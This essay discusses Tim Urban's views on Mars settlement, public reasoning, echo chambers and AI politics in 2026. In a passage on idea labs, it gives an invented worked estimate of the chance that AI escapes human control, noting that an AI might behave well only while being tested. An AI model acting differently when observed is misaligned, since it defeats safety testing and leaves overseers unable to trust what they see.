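Urban is almost as excited about Mars as he is about Neuralink. He told Fridman that the Moon landing was a great achievement but not a great leap for life, and compared it to a fish that gives the shore a high five and goes back into the water. A real leap would be a settlement that could survive if ships from Earth stopped coming, rebuild a population of billions and eventually recolonise Earth. Musk thinks this would take about a million people. Urban gave no calculation for this figure, but supposed that the settlers would have to be unusually skilled.

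The figure of a million settlers may be too low. Earlier in the same conversation, Urban explained that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because nobody can do all the mining, chemistry and manufacturing involved. He also wondered how long humanity would need to build one iPhone if a witch made every human invention disappear. A million settlers would face a milder version of this problem, on a planet where they could not breathe outdoors. They could bring machines, but would have to learn to make replacements for all the essential ones.

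Urban says SpaceX exists partly to give people a great adventure and partly as life insurance for the species. He said an alien who had bet on human extinction would hate to see us put our eggs in two baskets. He conceded that an AI war could reach both planets, which matters more than he made it sound. If each planet had an independent 10% chance of losing its whole population, the chance of losing both would be only 1%. But if there were also a 5% chance that a hostile AI would kill everyone on both planets, even a successful settlement couldn't bring the total risk below 5%.

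The insurance is also less useful in smaller disasters. Urban thought humanity would be fine as a species if three quarters of all people died at random. That would leave about two billion people on Earth, 2,000 times the population of Musk's settlement, and they would have breathable air, which Mars lacks. Mars would matter most after a disaster that killed practically everyone on Earth but did not spread to Mars, such as a very large asteroid impact. If AI is the greatest threat to our existence, as Musk believed in 2017, then a settlement on Mars mostly insures against lesser threats.

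### The $10,000 bet

Around 2018, while drunk, Urban bet a friend $10,000 that a human would set foot on Mars by the end of 2030. The friend thought it would not happen in their lifetimes. By 2022 Urban was less confident of the date, but still expected a landing around then. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient trip only about every 26 months. Urban had already given up on the late-2024 departure window, and thought he had two chances left for a landing, in 2027 and 2029.

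He has now effectively lost the first of these, since a crew landing in 2027 would have to leave about now and none is ready. The next launch window opens around the end of 2028, and the one after that comes too late for the bet. Urban said that SpaceX would first want to send a ship around Mars and land one with cargo. In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon and would start on a Mars city in about five to seven years, which means 2031 at the earliest. Unless SpaceX has since become much more ambitious, Urban's chance of winning is probably no more than a few per cent. His broader claim, that people will land on Mars within his lifetime, is still quite plausible.

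### Musk as an AI developer

When Fridman asked about AI in 2022, the Musk project he mentioned was Tesla's Autopilot. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the following year, and it has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX, which was supposed to help humanity survive disasters such as a rogue AI, now develops advanced AI itself.

Musk could defend this with the argument he gave Urban in 2017. If nobody can stop the development of superintelligence, one more developer makes it less likely that a single group will control it. But another competitor may also push the others to work faster, and Musk had warned Urban against developing superintelligence too far before people could merge with it. AI has since advanced a great deal, while Neuralink is still testing whether its implants are safe and useful for people who are paralysed.

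## His case that better public reasoning comes first

Urban's book about politics began as a short post about technology. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that in mid-2016, while reading about future technologies, he began to worry that people would mess them up. He set out to write about a thousand words in a day on why technology kept growing while people became less wise, but the project took six years. Mounk, in *Tim Urban on Everything*, says the manuscript reached 300,000 words before Urban cut it to 100,000. Liv Boeree made him promise to give a tenth of his net worth to a person or organisation he loathed if he missed a deadline for the draft, which he sent in four hours late.

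Politics was the subject Urban least wanted to write about. In Clearer Thinking's *What's wrong with society, and how can we fix it?* (2023), he told Spencer Greenberg that he did so partly because of AI. Writing about AI had made him afraid of how badly things could go, while American society seemed to be getting worse at discussing anything. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he gave an example of a decision he expected society to face, which was what to do when parents can pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. He said this may be possible soon, at first only for the rich. He thought his writing about the future would be pointless if Americans' squabbling led to a civil war first.

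Urban thinks a society's ability to reason together matters more than its current policy on any one technology, because technology makes both good and bad outcomes more extreme.

### The two minds and the ladder

Urban divides a person's thinking into two parts. The primitive mind is instinctive and tribal, and he describes it as software written for someone living in 50,000 BC. The higher mind seeks truth and can override the primitive mind. In his usual example, the primitive mind wants to finish a bag of Skittles because it mistakes them for a rare source of calories, while the higher mind knows they are junk.

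Urban thinks that people who identify with an idea feel an attack on it as an attack on themselves, and look for reasons to keep it. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, he said people can treat an idea like a machine, which they want others to kick to find out whether it breaks, or like a baby, in which case they see anyone who kicks it as a monster.

The ladder shows which mind is winning, and Urban described its four rungs to Greenberg. On the top rung, a person thinks like a scientist and follows the evidence wherever it leads. On the second, he thinks like a sports fan, who sees every close call in his team's favour but grudgingly accepts a replay that clearly shows otherwise. On the third, he thinks like an attorney, who can discuss evidence all day but will never conclude that his client is guilty. On the bottom rung he is a zealot, who sees no need to argue and thinks people who disagree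 are probably terrible. The most important gap is between the fan and the attorney, because nothing can change the attorney's mind.

Urban draws the ladder as a vertical axis that crosses the usual left-right political axis. It ranks how people think instead of what they think, so a socialist and a libertarian can both stand at the top. His rough test for the low rungs is whether you can guess all of someone's political views after hearing one. If you can, that person probably got them from their tribe. The test is unfair to people with consistent principles, because a libertarian's views on drugs, taxes and guns are easy to predict even if he has thought hard about each.

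As evidence that politics pulls people down the ladder, Urban cites a 2016 brain-scanning study. By his account, researchers challenged about 20 of each participant's views, half of them political. Participants were fairly willing to change their minds about whether Thomas Edison was a good person, for example, but much less willing on issues like abortion. The political challenges also produced more activity in brain regions associated with emotion and identity. Urban admitted to Fridman that he was getting out of his depth on the neuroscience, but his argument depends only on the observation that people defend some beliefs much harder than others.

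Greenberg asked whether the two minds match "system one" and "system two", psychologists' terms for quick intuition and slow, deliberate thought. Urban doubted it, because he suspects that people rely heavily on slow thought to defend their tribe's beliefs. If so, intelligence is poor protection against low-rung thinking, since clever people are better at arguing for conclusions they already hold.

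### Idea labs and echo chambers

Urban knew no good word for the opposite of an echo chamber, a group that punishes attacks on its ideas, so he coined "idea lab" for a group that welcomes them. Most people belong to both kinds of group. He told Fridman about a friend's new boyfriend who sat through one of their circle's usual debates and asked the next day whether everything was okay after the fight.

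Urban thinks that two people who criticise each other freely are about 50% smarter together than either is alone, and that on a much larger scale this is how scientists discovered quantum mechanics. The 50% is a figure of speech, but a theorem by the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet shows why independent thinking matters. Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they think independently and then vote, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. With 101 people, it will be right about 98% of the time. If everyone copies the first speaker, the group will be right only 60% of the time, however large it is.

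The same theorem has a gloomier implication for AI. If each person is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a question unlike any they have faced, a majority of 101 independent voters will be right only about 2% of the time. Discussion can do better if at least one person has good evidence and can persuade the others.

To use invented numbers, suppose a woman claims there is a 10% chance that an AI will escape human control and kill most people within 20 years. In an idea lab, the others ask how she got that number. She gives an 80% chance that AI will become powerful enough, a 50% chance that it will then have dangerous goals, and a 25% chance that nobody will stop it in time, which multiply to 10%. One listener thinks developers would notice the problem in weaker systems first, and lowers the 25% to 5%, which makes the total 2%. Another replies that an AI might behave well only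 while people are testing it, and suggests 15%, or 6% overall. They still disagree, but they now know it is mostly about how well safety tests work, which researchers can investigate.

In an echo chamber, people who fear AI call the man who said 2% a shill for the industry, while AI enthusiasts in their own echo chamber say the woman who said 10% belongs to a doomsday cult and don't ask about her numbers.

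Urban told Harbinger that echo chambers also do lasting damage. Their members hear so many weak versions of the other side's arguments that they stop listening before they hear a strong one, much as a flu shot protects people from real flu. False alarms similarly make people stop listening. Urban took COVID seriously in January 2020 because Boeree and another friend, who rarely raise alarms, told him to get masks. People who warn about AI need the same kind of credibility, and they will lose it if they exaggerate.

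### From AI safety to free speech

Urban's 2022 answer about AI safety ended in a defence of free speech, a subject Fridman probably brought up. Urban called free speech the mechanism that lets society's "big brain" think. He said it requires both the First Amendment, which stops the government from punishing speech, and a culture in which people don't destroy each other for saying the wrong thing.

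In 2023 he described to Fridman what happens when that culture fails, using one curve for what people think about a subject and another for what they say in public. In a healthy society the two match. When people fear for their jobs or reputations, the curves separate, and society can no longer use what many of its members know. Urban wants harsh criticism of ideas to continue, but objects to campaigns to get people fired for holding them. He seems to have used fear of AI as an example of an ordinary subject, on which opinions form a single hump, whereas on a very politicised subject they form two.

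### Seeing four feet ahead

When Fridman asked whether anyone can define a good future, Urban said most people would like one without disease, poverty or involuntary death, but he declined to say how to get there. He thinks communists went wrong by being far too sure of their route and treating it as a religion they could not update. He compared open discussion to a flashlight in fog that might let a society see "four feet ahead instead of one foot".

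He tries to be equally careful about himself. He told Fridman that after reading three or so things on a new development in AI, he is tempted to give a talk, but then realises that he would just be "spouting out the opinion of the person I just read".

Urban illustrates this kind of overconfidence with a graph of confidence against knowledge. On the ideal diagonal line, people are as confident as their knowledge justifies. Beginners are far above the line, on what he calls Child's Hill, because they have adopted someone else's conviction without the knowledge behind it. When they find out how little they know, they fall into an "insecure canyon" below the line, and only then start to climb Grown-Up Mountain. Urban says he arrived at college on Child's Hill and came down by arguing with people who knew more than he did.

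He also told Fridman that he can probably think about AI with his higher mind, because he doesn't identify with any position on it. But someone can be calm and open-minded about AI and still know too little to add anything to what he has read.

### Illiberalism and AI

Mounk asked Urban whether excitement about AI was just the usual tendency to think one's own time is special. Urban thought it partly was. He expected people to overrate some changes and overlook the new jobs AI creates, but he also called AI "obviously a great candidate" for something unprecedented. With Harbinger he mentioned AI only in passing, apparently as something that might one day deal with disease, poverty and the other big dangers for us.

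Urban spends far more of these interviews on illiberalism. He compares liberal democracy to a house in which progressives and conservatives argue about what to change. He describes Donald Trump's MAGA movement and what he calls social justice fundamentalism, which others call wokeness, as two wrecking balls outside the house. He distinguishes social justice fundamentalism from the older social justice tradition of Martin Luther King, who wanted the country to keep its liberal promises.

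On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked Urban what pushback his book had received. Urban said most of it came from people who wondered why he had spent so long on wokeness when the country faced fascists, nuclear weapons and AI. He answered that illiberalism makes all these dangers worse. He called it "the foundational threat underneath all the other threats", because a society that can't think together will mishandle the rest. When Fridman asked whether it was the biggest problem of all, Urban said that it might be, but that he wouldn't bet on it.

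Urban's claim is therefore mainly about causes, and it could be right even if AI is much more dangerous in itself than poor public reasoning. Suppose that AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics each carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that better public reasoning would reduce each risk by a tenth. The three reductions would add up to about 1.5 percentage points, as much as reducing the AI risk alone by 30%. But nobody knows whether a tenth is realistic, and it may be much easier to improve the safety practices of a few AI companies than the way a whole country reasons.

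### Is it specific and fast enough?

Urban's remedy leaves open what a government should do about AI. The idea lab in the illustration produced estimates from 2% to 10%, and an official deciding whether to approve or block a new model would still need to judge how much risk is acceptable. Urban can fairly reply that he never promised more. When Fridman joked that the ladder was a framework for fixing everything, Urban objected that it was only a way to think about how people collaborate. But this reply weakens the claim that better public reasoning should come first, since specialists can work on AI policy while everyone else learns to argue better. Much of the evidence about AI is also inside the companies that build it, and free speech doesn't oblige them to publish their test results, though it may protect an employee who reveals a problem.

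The history Urban cites suggests that the remedy may also be too slow. He told Harbinger about the writer Tobias Rose-Stockwell's idea that a new medium brings euphoria, then a valley of chaos, and finally better norms. American newspapers were wildly partisan in the country's early years, and Urban thinks people could trust The New York Times by 1930 or 1940, well over a century later. He adds that new media now arrive every few years, so society may still be in one valley when it enters the next.

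Urban is more hopeful about the fear of speaking out. He told Greenberg that this fear could disappear very quickly, because online mobs are full of cowards who join in only while it is safe. He told Mounk that awareness and courage reinforce each other, with each person who speaks up making it easier for the next. This seems plausible for opinions that people already hold but hide. Losing the fear would help less with AI, because most people would have to learn about it before they had much to say.

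### The dispute over his politics

Fridman told Urban that he was still more worried about nuclear weapons than about wokeism, and that he saw liberal society's "immune system" already responding to wokeism. Urban replied that the ideology itself scared him less than how easily it had taken over universities, medical journals and companies. He said Trump's rise had scared him in the same way, because it showed that the country was vulnerable to a demagogue.

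Urban had expected attacks from the left, but told Greenberg that he got few. He suspected that many of his critics in the middle had not read the book. Their criticism may have been harsher than his summary of it.

His choice of emphasis partly reflects his position. He told Greenberg that at least three-quarters of his readers are on the left, so defying the left was what scared him as a writer. He admitted that a church group in northern Texas would probably throw him out if he told them Joe Biden had won the election fairly. A New York blogger's fears are weak evidence of what most threatens the country. Someone who fears for elections above all could reasonably say that he should have written more about Trump, because AI laws depend on a working government. Urban could reply that such laws also depend on experts who dare to say what they think. His general point, that fear makes groups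 stupid, holds whichever side he should have criticised more.

### AI and the parties in autumn 2026

Urban told Fridman that America's political divide had become a whirlpool that pulls in every subject. He had hoped that COVID would unite people, since criticizing a virus offends no one, but masks and lockdowns soon became symbols of the left. By his account, leading Democrats distrusted the vaccine while Trump was promoting it, and the two sides switched positions once Biden was president.

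AI showed some signs of going the same way in autumn 2026. In September Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law to regulate the leading AI developers, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, two written by Democrats and a third with one Republican backer.

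But the public had not split as it did over masks. The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Those votes are limited evidence of agreement about AI itself, because opponents were worried about bills, water and pollution and may have had no opinion on superintelligence.

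Urban fears that voters will take their opinions on AI from their party, but disagreement between the parties would not by itself prove him right. Sacks's accusation might be correct, since rules that only rich companies can afford to follow do protect them from competitors, and people on the high rungs would check each bill for this. Trump has created a good test of Urban's fear. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). If Republican voters became less worried about AI after his "hoax" remark and more open to regulation after this one, AI is probably in the whirlpool already.
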